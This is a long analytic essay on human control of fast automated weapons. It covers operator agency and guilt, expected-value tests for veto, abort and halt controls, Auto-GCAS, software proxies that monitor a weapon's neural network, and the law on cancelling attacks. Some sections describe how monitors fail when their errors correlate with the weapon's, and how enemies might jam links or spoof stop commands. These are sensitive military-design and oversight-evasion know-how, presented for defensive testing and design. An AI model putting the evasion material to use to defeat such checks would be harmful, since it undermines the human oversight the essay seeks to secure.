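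Drone crews have described feeling powerless in combat, but for reasons other than automation. The Psychologist reports that crews of British Reaper drones sometimes had to hold fire because civilians might die, and watch while a sniper or other attackers shot at friendly soldiers. A rule left them "powerless to intervene", although they controlled working weapons. In Common Dreams (2013), a former worker in the US drone programme recalled seeing soldiers die at the roadside in Afghanistan because the drone's sensors had not detected a bomb. These accounts suggest that watching harm without being able to stop it can be very distressing, but they don't show that automation causes the same distress, particularly if the operator sees only symbols.

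At least one operator of a very fast weapon does not sound frustrated. Dmytro, a 27-year-old Ukrainian whose Patriot crew shot down a Russian Kinzhal missile over Kyiv in May 2023, told hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile* that he sometimes has "maybe one second to think". He said the relief when a target goes down is indescribable. When he hears a siren on leave, he wants to rush back to his Patriot. He does more than watch, because he has to turn the radar towards each threat within about five seconds. Either this task or his unit's success in shooting down more than 50 targets may protect his sense of agency.

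He was a serving soldier speaking publicly in wartime, so he had good reasons not to complain. Few others have spoken. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* notes that only a handful of airmen had told their stories almost two decades after the Predator drone's first armed mission. Operators who felt nothing in particular probably have even less reason to talk to a journalist.

### Boredom and loss of skill

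Operators get bored when they have too little to do, but they can have plenty to watch and still be frustrated because they can't affect it. The same crew could feel both within an hour. The main evidence of boredom is the American general's description of Patriot duty and research on long periods of monitoring. The delivery-drone experiments provide little evidence about boredom, because something went wrong in every 40-second video and participants had to explain each decision in writing.

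Shift lengths vary widely. Dmytro works for 24 hours and then has a day off, if the attacks allow it. A shift in an Israeli Iron Dome battery, which shoots down rockets and drones, lasts about three and a half hours, according to Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*. Shorter shifts limit boredom but don't give operators more control, so they could help a bored crew without helping a frustrated one.

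The loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about can happen even to a contented operator. After months of training in the United States, Dmytro still needed about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. An operator whose gun nearly always runs in automatic mode could serve for years without getting that much practice, and might not notice until the gun failed.

Moral judgement may also need practice. *Tools of war and virtue* discusses this worry using a story from Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons researcher and former US Army Ranger. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six approached with goats. She was a lookout for the Taliban, so the laws of war technically allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. If machines took over such decisions, soldiers might lose the habit of recognising what they ought not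 to do.

This is an argument, and nobody has measured such a loss in the story. It also applies to some operators more than others. The operator of a gun that shoots only at missiles has few moral decisions to practise, while infantry who let a machine choose human targets would give up many.

### Guilt and detachment

A crew can feel responsible for a failed interception without feeling guilty, because it may believe it did nothing wrong. The laboratory studies measured responsibility, so their scores can't be used to estimate how many operators would lie awake over a failure.

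Israeli crews described something closer to guilt after the war with Iran in June 2025. Major L., who commands an Iron Dome battery, told Ynet that after a missed interception "you ask whether we could've done something differently" or whether it was beyond the crew's capabilities. Her unit reviews every event. A review could answer her question if it established whether anyone still had time to act, as well as what the crew did. The answer might be a relief to a crew that had no time. It would be useful to a crew that had ten seconds and missed something, though it might also be painful.

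Detachment can be a way of coping, or it can mean that an operator has stopped caring. Staff Sergeant A., a technician in the same battery, spent six months of the war in Lebanon watching interceptions succeed and fail without carrying them out. "You can't stop your shift, can't freeze or mourn," he said. He detached himself from each failure so that he could keep working, but he also spoke of defending his own home and family, so he had clearly not stopped caring.

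Critics of autonomous weapons worry that operators will stop seeing killing as something they do. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, said in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that an operator surrounded by screens comes to treat killing as "a form of workflow management". This is an expert's opinion about where the technology leads and is not backed by measurements of operators.

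Interviews with Reaper crews suggest the opposite. A researcher who spoke to 45 serving and 21 former crew members, and to 24 spouses and partners, wrote in The Psychologist that the crews were acutely aware of what their actions meant. The harm to them seemed to come from continuing to care. But Reaper crews watch people on video for hours and choose when to fire, while a missile defence operator sees a track vanish from a display and may never learn what was inside the target. The crews' experience is therefore good evidence that distance alone doesn't cause detachment, but much weaker evidence about automation.

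Weak agency could also lead to detachment by reducing attention. Pagliari and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to events outside their control, remembered them less well and showed weaker brain responses to errors. An operator affected in this way may care about the outcome and still miss the detail that explains a failure.

### More to do

If a lack of involvement weakens the sense of agency, giving operators more work might restore it. In the autopilot experiment, participants felt more in control when they turned a wheel to set a heading that the computer had already chosen, which suggests that even dull work helps. But making a sailor copy out a computer's firing solution would take time and add a chance of error, without letting the sailor decide anything.

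Giving operators real choices can also worsen results. In the delivery-drone experiment, people with only one available action saved the most drones, because the AI left them the right one in every trial until the last. No real weapon is that reliable. Among the people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous chose better, but they rated their autonomy after learning how they had done, so success may have made them feel autonomous rather than the reverse.

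People with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so operators may not need many options, as long as the options are real. With a very fast weapon, operators have to make those choices before or between engagements. An operator who helps to draw the firing zone, rehearses with it and decides when to turn the gun on influences every shot. It is uncertain whether this produces a lasting sense of agency, because the experiments measured how people felt about actions that took effect within seconds, and a firing rule may not take effect for weeks.

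### Better explanations

Pagliari and her co-authors argue that people feel more agency when a system explains its decisions, and that this makes them more willing to accept the system. Acceptance matters to a navy because crews tend to leave a system switched off if they distrust it. In the experiment with the moving dots, participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the computer displayed its confidence and 79 per cent when it didn't.

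That display was accurate because the researchers had matched the computer's confidence to its actual performance. If a weapon, like Devitt's robot in fog, showed more confidence than its performance justified, its operator would relax at the wrong moment and still feel in control.

Explanations also take time to read, and with 4.5 seconds before launch, an operator can perhaps take in one word or symbol. The crew can study the rest in a rehearsal beforehand or a review afterwards. A replay that shows which rule the system applied and why can't restore control over the shot, but it can help operators connect the settings they chose with what the gun did.

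### An honest job description

Many operators' official role sounds like full supervision. A more accurate description for the operator of a close-in gun might read: "You help decide when the gun is in automatic mode. You usually cannot judge a target before the gun fires at it. You can stop it from engaging the next one, and you must report anything that looked wrong."

Faas and colleagues recommend explaining clearly where an overseer's responsibility ends, partly so that nobody makes the overseer a scapegoat. An honest explanation might also spare operators some guilt about shots they could not have stopped. But operators who hear that they can't affect an engagement may stop watching it, so the explanation should be equally clear about what they can still change and why the next engagement depends on what they notice in this one. None of the experiments tested such an explanation, so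 the case for it rests on fairness and common sense.

The description has to match the crew's real authority. If a captain says that operators may stop the gun but reprimands anyone who does, operators will quickly learn that they aren't really allowed to stop it.

### Controls that do nothing

A designer could strengthen operators' sense of agency by adding a button that does nothing. Pagliari and colleagues write that illusions of control are common when people work with machines. They see an ethical problem in creating these illusions deliberately, but also a possible benefit, because an operator who feels in control may stay alert and be more prepared to take over.

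A false stop button would deceive an operator who believed it worked. It would also mislead the captain, and perhaps a court, about who could have stopped the weapon. In the last trial of the delivery-drone experiment, most participants had several buttons that could not save the drone, and they felt more responsible than the people who had only one. This suggests that an operator with a false stop button could feel guilty about a death that no one at the console could have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices" because they make human oversight look real when it isn't.

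A false button would also be dangerous, because an operator might spend the only available seconds pressing it instead of warning another ship. Once crews found out, they would have reason to doubt every other control on the panel.

A control can have a real effect even if it cannot stop the current shot. A button marked "doubt" could record the time and the track for later review, and warn the crew that the next engagement may need a check. Its label and the training would make clear that it does not stop the shot. But the message has to reach someone, and on USS Gettysburg the operator's report that the fighter was friendly reportedly got stuck in the computer.

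## When an override helps, and how to design one

A working stop button can still do harm, because an operator can use it to stop a right shot as well as a wrong one. Whether a weapon should have such a button depends on how often each would happen and how serious the consequences would be.

### Good stops and bad stops

Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong to engage a target, d the chance that the operator stops a wrong engagement in time, and f the chance that the operator stops a right one. W is the cost of a wrong shot and M the cost of a missed threat. On an average engagement, a veto prevents harm worth p·d·W and causes harm worth (1 − p)·f·M, so it helps if

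p·d·W > (1 − p)·f·M

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 engagements (p = 0.01), and the operator stops 30 per cent of wrong engagements and 2 per cent of right ones. In 10,000 engagements, the operator stops 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 198 of the 9,900 right ones. If a wrong shot is as bad as a missed threat, the veto does more harm than good, because it prevents an average of 0.003M of harm per engagement and causes 0.0198M, where M is the harm from one missed threat. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the veto helps, because it prevents 0.03M and still causes only 0.0198M.

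The weapon may also have to wait so that the operator has time to act. If the wait lets through another 1 per cent of real threats, the loss rises to 0.0297 and almost all of the gain disappears. A compulsory pause, such as the five seconds ARI proposes, also has to make up for the extra threats it lets through.

The next table shows how bad a wrong shot must be, compared with a missed threat, before a veto helps. The values of d and f are invented.

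| Situation | p | d | f | A veto helps if W is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above, without a pause | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 6.6 × M |
| The same, with a pause that lets through 1% more threats | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 9.9 × M |
| A machine that is wrong as often as Patriot was in 2003 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 × M |
| A very reliable machine with a less alert operator | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 200 × M |
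| An operator who can only guess | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99 × M |

As a machine becomes more reliable, it makes fewer errors for its operator to catch, and the operator gets worse at catching them. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) calls this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A veto over a highly reliable weapon may therefore be worth very little, unless a wrong shot would be catastrophic.

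Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, describe a Soviet officer who declined to report a missile warning that his computers had given their highest reliability rating. The warning was false, and reporting it might have led to nuclear retaliation. When W is that large, even an operator who rarely catches an error is worth having.

No manual gives values for W and M. A captain and the families of an airliner's passengers may disagree about how to weigh the passengers' lives against those of the ship's crew. M also depends on what else protects the ship, since a second gun that would hit half of the missed missiles roughly halves the expected harm from a bad stop. p changes with the surroundings, so the same gun and crew may need a veto near a busy airport but be better off without one during a missile attack in an empty sea.

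Commanders also influence d and f by how they treat operators. Jensen and Sharp expect operators to distrust their own judgement when it differs from the machine's, and want commanders to encourage them to step in when needed. They would also punish operators who step in without justification and make things worse. The threat of punishment would probably lower both d and f.

### Adding time to the calculation

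The veto test is a narrow use of a method from Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method compares the expected value of each choice, which requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones. For weapons, most of these numbers are secret or don't exist. The method is still useful because anyone who applies it to argue for a veto must say roughly how good the operator would have to be.

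Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis considered only the accuracy of decisions. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, studied decisions that also had to be made quickly.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an airliner whose engine fails on the runway. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should brake. Above it, the aircraft can no longer stop safely, so the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

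Inagaki built a probability model that includes false alerts, misunderstanding, hesitation and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. Within that model, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority while the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

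Pilots have to work out that "engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" as well. In an experiment with two colleagues, he found that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority was handed back and forth.

A ship's crew could use the same arrangement. In the earlier timing example, the crew had about 44 seconds to judge the slower missile. For most of that time, the system could require a person's approval to fire. In the last few seconds before the latest possible launch, it could switch to firing unless somebody forbids it. Against the faster missile, the crew had only 4.5 seconds, so the system would have to use the second rule from the start.

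The comparison with an airliner is weaker on one point. If an airliner's engine has really failed, the aircraft's speed determines which action is right. As a suspected missile gets closer, waiting becomes more dangerous, but the computer may not be able to identify it any more reliably. The computer would take over the decision because time had run out, with the same error rate as before.

Whether a timed veto is the best arrangement also depends on what is measured. Inagaki reports a simulation of an emergency procedure in a nuclear power station that compared three arrangements: the computer acts once the operator approves, acts unless the operator objects in time, or acts and then informs the operator. The procedure finished fastest with the timed veto, but the operator's mental workload was lightest when the computer acted first and informed the operator afterwards. A crew that is already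 overloaded may do better with fewer vetoes and a good summary of what the machine has done.

### What the operator can stop

A veto is only one kind of command. Each of the others gives the operator different information to act on and has different consequences when the operator is wrong.

| Command | What it changes | What a mistaken command costs |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | One engagement, before the weapon fires | One threat may get through |
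| Abort | One weapon already in flight | The same, with less time for another shot |
| Halt | All later engagements | Every threat may get through until someone restarts the system |
| Change of mode | How the system handles later engagements | The crew may misunderstand what the system will do next |

An abort also gives the operator the interceptor's flight time to decide, and some interceptors send back data from their own seekers. If the extra time and data raised d from 0.3 to 0.5 and left f unchanged, an abort would help once a wrong shot was about four times as bad as a missed threat. However, M would be higher than for a veto because an abort comes so late in the attack.

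Halting a machine-speed weapon after it makes a mistake can prevent more harm than it causes. Let q be the chance that the next engagement will be wrong, W the harm done by a wrong engagement, and M the harm done by missing a real threat. Halting the system helps if q·W is greater than (1 − q)·M. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a missed threat, q has to be above about 9 per cent for a halt to help. A machine that is wrong once in 100 engagements is far below that threshold, so halting it on a hunch does more harm than good. Once the operator has seen it fire at a friendly ship, q may be 50 per cent or more, because whatever caused the error is probably still present. When USS Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, for instance, the chaff cloud was still there after the first burst.

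An operator with a veto has to judge a target before the shot, often from a few symbols, while an operator who can halt further firing can use the result of the previous shot, which is much better evidence. That evidence of a mistake comes only after the first wrong shot, so a halt works for a gun that fires many shots, each doing little harm, but not for a weapon whose first mistake could kill hundreds of people.

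Changing the mode is the most flexible command and the easiest to get wrong. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. Its pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in a different mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. Even experts can disagree about what a mode does. Inagaki writes that in the "automatic special" mode of Aegis, an operator has to press the fire button, whereas Kahn and colleagues describe Auto-Special as firing by itself. One description may be out of date, but a sailor who believed the wrong one would either expect Aegis to wait for the button when it wouldn't, or expect it to fire by itself when it wouldn't. A label such as "FIRES WITHOUT ASKING" would be harder to misunderstand.

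An override should also make clear whether the operator or the software is in control. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to climb away from the runway, then pushed the controls to descend without cancelling that command. The autopilot corrected for his push as if it were a disturbance, he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. A weapon operator who turns a gun away from a target could have the same problem if the tracking software is still running and turns it back.

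### When nobody answers

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that the operator can veto fires, and one that needs the operator's approval does not. If no useful answer can be expected from the operator, firing is better when (1 − p)·M is greater than p·W.

Under this rule, a ship's gun that is wrong once in 100 engagements should fire unless a wrong shot is more than 99 times as bad as letting a missile through. A drone that searches for tanks and is wrong once in 20 should hold fire if a wrong shot is more than 19 times as bad as letting the tank escape. An escaped tank is a minor setback that somebody can deal with later, and most people would consider mistakenly destroying a full bus far more than 19 times as bad. The same rule therefore makes firing the default for the gun and holding fire the default for the drone.

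The system also needs to detect whether a missing answer is due to a broken link. An operator who says nothing may have looked at the target and agreed, but silence is evidence of that only if the link works. The console could send a short signal every second to show that the link works, and the weapon could go to its default as soon as several signals in a row failed to arrive. Otherwise the weapon might lose time waiting out a whole pause for an answer that couldn't come.

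An enemy can choose when to jam the link. If the weapon is set to hold fire without a link, jamming can disarm it. If it is set to fire, jamming removes the human check, and the enemy can then send decoys to use up its ammunition. Designers should choose the default that would do less harm if exploited. When a gun and its console are on the same ship, connecting them by cable can avoid much of the problem.

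### Stopping and starting an attack

An operator might also be allowed to order an attack on a target the machine has left alone, but the odds are very different from those for a veto.

Most of the tracks a ship's system decides not to fire at are airliners, fishing boats, friendly aircraft and birds. Suppose one in 1,000 is a threat, and an operator with the same skill that made the veto worthwhile orders fire at 30 per cent of the threats and 2 per cent of everything else. In 10,000 such tracks, the operator would hit three threats and about 200 harmless objects. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the harm is more than 600 times the benefit.

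The case for letting an operator start an attack is stronger when the operator knows of a specific gap in the machine's rules. In the earlier firing-rule example, the system ignored a slow attack drone because the rule's minimum speed was set too high. A crew that can see such a drone approaching from a hostile coast needs some way to shoot, and it is judging one suspicious track rather than choosing among 10,000 ordinary ones. A navy could let any qualified person on watch halt the gun but require a named officer, and perhaps a second person, to attack a target that the system had rejected. The USS Vincennes case would be a good test of such a rule, since the crew decided to attack an airliner that the ship's system had correctly recorded as climbing.

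### Keeping the enemy off the stop button

If an enemy can trigger a stop, f no longer measures the operator's judgement. In the example without a pause, an enemy who sent a false stop command in only one attack in 100 would do as much damage as the pause did and leave almost no gain from the veto. An enemy who could do it every time would prevent the weapon from ever engaging them.

An attacker outside the ship would find it hard to operate a physical switch on the console. For remote commands, the weapon can require a cryptographic signature, which shows that the sender has the right key, and a number that changes with each message, so that nobody can record an old command and replay it. Checking both takes a computer almost no time. Captured equipment may still contain a valid key, so commanders need a way to cancel keys quickly.

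Designers could also let remote commands delay a single engagement and allow only the crew on board to halt the whole system. Or they could make a remote halt expire after a short time unless someone renews it. Either limit reduces what an impostor could gain by sending commands to a defensive gun. An expiring halt would be reckless on a drone over a town, though, because the command might be genuine and the drone would resume searching for targets when the halt expired.

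An enemy can also exploit an override by imitating a friendly pilot on the radio to deceive the operators. Crews and pilots can agree on a code word beforehand, but a pilot with a missile a few seconds behind may forget it. Ignoring every call without the code word would repeat the mistake made on USS Gettysburg, where calls to cease fire went unheeded. Accepting a doubtful call may be right if it stops a single engagement and other defences remain, but probably not if it halts all of the ship's defences.

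### A machine that acts last

Fighter aircraft already have a fast automatic system designed carefully around human authority. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Here the pilot acts first and the machine intervenes, but the pilot can still override it.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that automatically keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. The computer locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and checks whether its predicted path will hit the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned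 them off, and they could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness or no longer knew which way was up.

Engineers therefore needed to know how late the machine could act. Test pilots flew towards the ground under various conditions, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated how anxious they had been. The tests showed that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull would just clear the terrain. The whole system has to work within those 1.5 seconds, allowing for any errors in its map and sensors.

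The pilot's override changed in a similar way. Pilots insisted on final authority, so the first test version always let them override the recovery. Mark Skoog of NASA, quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, said that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. Engineers then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. A pilot can still pull up harder, and can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* confirms that the pilot can end the recovery at any time.

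In terms of the veto test, the engineers lowered f. A pilot can still cancel as easily as before, but a startled twitch of the hand no longer counts as a command. Weapon designers could easily do the same with a guarded switch or a control that needs a firm push, as long as the extra effort takes only a fraction of a second.

They also lowered p by having the machine wait. Most dives towards the ground end with the pilot pulling up, so a system that acted early would usually be wrong. The nearest equivalent for a ship is to let the crew handle a target until automatic fire becomes unavoidable. Against the slower missile in the timing example, the crew has no time if the gun or launcher fires as soon as it has a track, and 44 seconds if it waits for the latest possible launch. Waiting that long would usually leave no time for a second shot, so a captain might allow the crew only 20 seconds.

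For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms increased their trust the most. The pilots also liked two arrow-shaped marks on the display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, because the marks helped them anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot might use the marks to fly closer to the ground than before. A ship's captain could make a similar mistake by letting unidentified aircraft come nearer because the ship's gun reliably waits until the last moment to fire.

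The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents, probably because its figures are from a different date. These saves are strong evidence for automatic recovery, but they don't show whether pilots should be able to cancel it, since none of those pilots needed to.

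Much of this success doesn't carry over to weapons. Engineers can map hills years in advance, but enemies can disguise themselves. A needless pull-up wastes a few seconds and may lose the pilot a target, whereas a needless missile can kill people who never agreed to the risk. The system's designers also ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding the ground, so it does nothing when there is doubt about whether it would help, according to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction*. A navy that adopted this ranking for its guns would have to accept that some missiles would hit because the guns held fire in uncertain cases.

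### Software in the operator's place

If people are too slow to veto a shot, software could do it. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes a mixed team of people and programs to watch over autonomous weapons. Two of the three researchers work for the contractor ASRC Federal, and the third works for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab.

The paper's title comes from its comparison of combat AI with elephants, which ancient armies trained for battle but could not always predict. In 266 BC the people of Megara covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at a besieging army's elephants, which fled. The besiegers afterwards kept pigs among their elephants so that the elephants would get used to them. Each elephant had a mahout, a handler who steered it while soldiers fought from a tower on its back.

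Feldman and colleagues want the same division of work. Soldiers would direct the weapons and plan the mission, while separate AI operators, the modern mahouts, would watch the weapon's neural network. They would see how strongly its layers respond and which parts of an image influence it, and look for behaviour that had become chaotic or suspiciously simple. They would have several models, built differently or trained on different data. If an enemy found a way to fool one model, the operators could switch to another or to conventional software.

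Since an enemy may jam the link to these operators, each weapon would also have software proxies nearby. A proxy would learn by shadowing the human operators in simulations and live training, much as self-driving car software learns from human driving. The proxy would monitor events and could raise an alert while the link worked, and it would take over supervision if the link failed.

The last safeguard is a simpler program with fixed rules. It would withdraw the weapon from combat if the weapon behaved abnormally or went too long without human supervision. This suits a drone or a ground vehicle that can turn back. A missile in its final seconds has nowhere to withdraw to, and a warship can't withdraw its last gun from an attack.

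Using several models would reduce the danger that one trick defeats every copy of the software. If three models are each wrong once in 100 engagements and their errors are independent, a weapon that follows the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. But Feldman and colleagues report no experiment, and the benefit depends on whether the models and proxies fail independently of the weapon.

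They probably won't. A proxy that uses the same camera gets the same foggy image, and one trained on the same pictures may have the same gaps. All three models would classify the heated cardboard truck from the earlier example as a truck. A proxy that monitors the network's inner workings has a better chance, because it might detect an unusual pattern without having to recognise the object. It would still miss an error that the weapon makes with complete confidence, when the activity inside the network looks normal.

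Suppose a proxy would catch 90 per cent of the weapon's errors if the two failed independently, and would block 2 per cent of correct shots. If the weapon is wrong once in 100 engagements, the proxy helps when a wrong shot is more than 2.2 times as bad as a missed threat. If four-fifths of the weapon's errors come from something that also makes the proxy fail, the proxy catches only 18 per cent of all errors, and it helps only when a wrong shot is more than 11 times as bad as a missed threat. The proxy then does worse than the human operator in the first example, although it is faster and needs no pause.

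A proxy trained to copy human operators also learns their mistakes. The operator in that example made 30 good stops and 198 bad ones in 10,000 engagements. If a proxy were trained on those records, most of the stops in its training data would be wrong, and the 70 errors the operator missed would count as acceptable behaviour. Someone would have to review the records and label each decision correctly before training. That is possible after an exercise, when the testers know what every target was, but much harder after a battle.

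Testers should therefore collect cases the weapon gets wrong and count how many the proxy catches, rather than measure the proxy's overall accuracy. A proxy that judges 99 per cent of cases correctly would still be useless if the weapon failed in the same 1 per cent. The tests should also include tricks that neither development team has seen, since an enemy will look for those.

A proxy without a link should be able to change only to a more cautious model. If it wrongly holds fire, it loses a target, but if it wrongly switches to a more aggressive model, the weapon can act in ways that no person has authorised. Feldman and colleagues suggest that operators might use a model with "unrestricted targeting" in very special conditions, though only under direct human control and probably with a time limit. Even switches to a more cautious model can be too frequent. Inagaki cites an experiment in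 which people did a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and switching too often disrupted their performance. Soldiers directing a weapon whose behaviour changed every few seconds might have similar trouble.

### A hold that ends by itself

People may avoid an emergency stop because restarting the system is slow and expensive. Thomas Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes a gentler override called an intervention, which temporarily changes an automated process and then lets it resume. Herrmann calls a system "intervenable" if its controls properly support such changes.

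One of his examples is the automatic brake in a lorry. When cars join the motorway close in front, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the system for a set time and then signalled that it was back on would solve both problems.

If a gun begins a new engagement every five seconds and a full stop takes a minute to reverse, a mistaken stop means 12 missed engagements, compared with two for a mistaken ten-second hold. The operator can therefore justify a hold on weaker evidence, and ten seconds may be long enough to ask the bridge whether a friendly helicopter has just taken off.

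Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much thought they require. Pausing a process is the easiest. Taking over the controls for a while is harder, and temporarily changing data or rules is harder still. At the highest levels, the user experiments with settings, changes how the system will behave later, or deals with side effects on other processes. In machine-speed combat, an operator can realistically pause the system and, with half a minute, might manage to exclude one sector from the firing zone, but should leave other interventions for rehearsals.

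He also wants systems to record every intervention and the reason for it. If operators keep making the same correction, someone should change the system permanently. For example, if operators have to hold fire every time their ship's own helicopter lands, the system needs a new rule for landings.

This work covers parking assistants, warehouses and smart homes, and Herrmann states that no empirical studies have yet derived the requirements for such controls. Automatic resumption is also the feature least suited to weapons. Restoring a lorry's automatic brake makes it safer, but a gun that resumes firing may still be pointing at the ship the operator was trying to protect. A defensive gun could show a countdown to resuming fire and let the operator extend the hold with one press. A weapon that attacks people or vehicles should stay stopped until a person restarts it.

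Herrmann also asks for controls that clearly show when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control throughout. Everyone affected should see this, including people who did not start the intervention. Such controls might have helped the Patriot crews whose order to get ready launched a missile in 2003.

### Testing with a bad link

An override that works in a quiet room with a perfect connection may be useless in combat. Suppose an operator needs six seconds to recognise an error and press the button, and the intervention window is eight seconds. If the picture takes half a second to arrive and the command takes half a second to return, the system stops with a second to spare. If each takes 1.5 seconds, the same correct decision takes effect a second too late.

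Links also drop out. In the example with the pause, where a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the veto barely helps. If the link works only 70 per cent of the time, the operator makes 70 per cent as many stops, good and bad, but the weapon still pauses before each engagement, so the pause does as much harm as before. The veto's benefit falls to 0.021 and its harm only to about 0.024, so it now does more harm than good, though a test with a perfect link would have shown it helping slightly.

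Defence engineers know that this kind of testing is lacking. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, looks at how armed forces could adopt software developed for civilian use. It proposes pilot projects with jamming-resistant links in 2026 and 2027, and tests under real operating conditions, including people working with the machines, in 2029 and 2030. That schedule is for military software in general, so an armed force has no reason to wait for the end of it to test whether its stop buttons work.

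A test of an override has to measure both d and f. To estimate a d of about 0.3 to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 80 wrong engagements. To estimate an f of about 0.02 to within 0.005, they need about 3,000 correct engagements. If the machine is wrong only once in 100 engagements, they would have to run about 8,000 engagements to see 80 errors.

Adding more errors would shorten the test but inflate the catch rate, because operators who meet an error every few minutes stay more alert than they would after a quiet month at sea. Testers could partly correct for this by inserting rare errors into ordinary shifts without warning, using simulated tracks while the weapon is safely disconnected. The crew would need to know that such tests happen, and a real alarm would have to look different enough that nobody dismissed it as another exercise.

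Puscas says the controls of an autonomous system should let operators observe its state, predict what it will do and influence it. Testers can check each property separately by freezing the exercise to ask the operator which mode the weapon is in and what it will fire at next, then measuring how long a stop command takes to take effect. If the operator answers wrongly, the fault is in the display or the training. If the answers are right and the weapon still fires, the fault is in the link or the time available, which more training won't fix.

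Another group should play the enemy by jamming the link at the worst moment, replaying old stop commands, imitating friendly pilots on the radio, and trying to make the weapon resume firing too early. The navy should learn from the exercise whether that group can stop the weapon at will.

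## Who is responsible when nobody could have intervened

Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes attack the wrong target, and its operator may see the mistake without being able to stop it. Suppose a commander sends a drone with no control link to search a zone for tanks. Twenty minutes after launch, an operator watching through another drone's camera sees it turn towards a bus. The operator can't abort the attack, and the passengers die. The laws of war place duties on the people who planned, launched and watched this attack, but most of their chances to carry out those duties had passed by the time the drone turned.

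### The duty to cancel an attack

The principle of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers take to follow these two principles, such as checking what a target is.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians as far as feasible. Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Defensive fire is also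 an attack under the protocol, so these duties apply to using a ship's gun as well as a drone.

The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The ICRC considers the duty to cancel an attack part of customary law, which binds all states, but under its version each side need only do everything feasible to cancel. Not every government accepts such claims. When Turkey agreed to a UN report on autonomous weapons in September 2026, it said for the record that it was not recognising the report's rules as settled customary law, according to a UN transcript.

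The operator who sees the bus can't cancel the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do it. Other states need not share this reading, but a court is unlikely to convict someone for failing to do the impossible. The operator still has to do what is possible, which includes telling the commander and holding back other drones with the same software. If the operator launches a second drone after seeing what the first one did, the missing abort command is no excuse, because the operator knew about the fault before launching it.

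It is harder to settle whether the duty reaches back to the commander who chose a weapon that nobody could recall. Governments argued about this at the last session of the UN expert group, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore objected that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person probably could not intervene meaningfully.

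Norway replied that the wording did not demand constant control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. Norway accepted that a decision made before activation is sometimes enough, but constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan added that acting carefully is different from being able to act. If the law required only care, a diligent commander would comply with it whatever the weapon could do.

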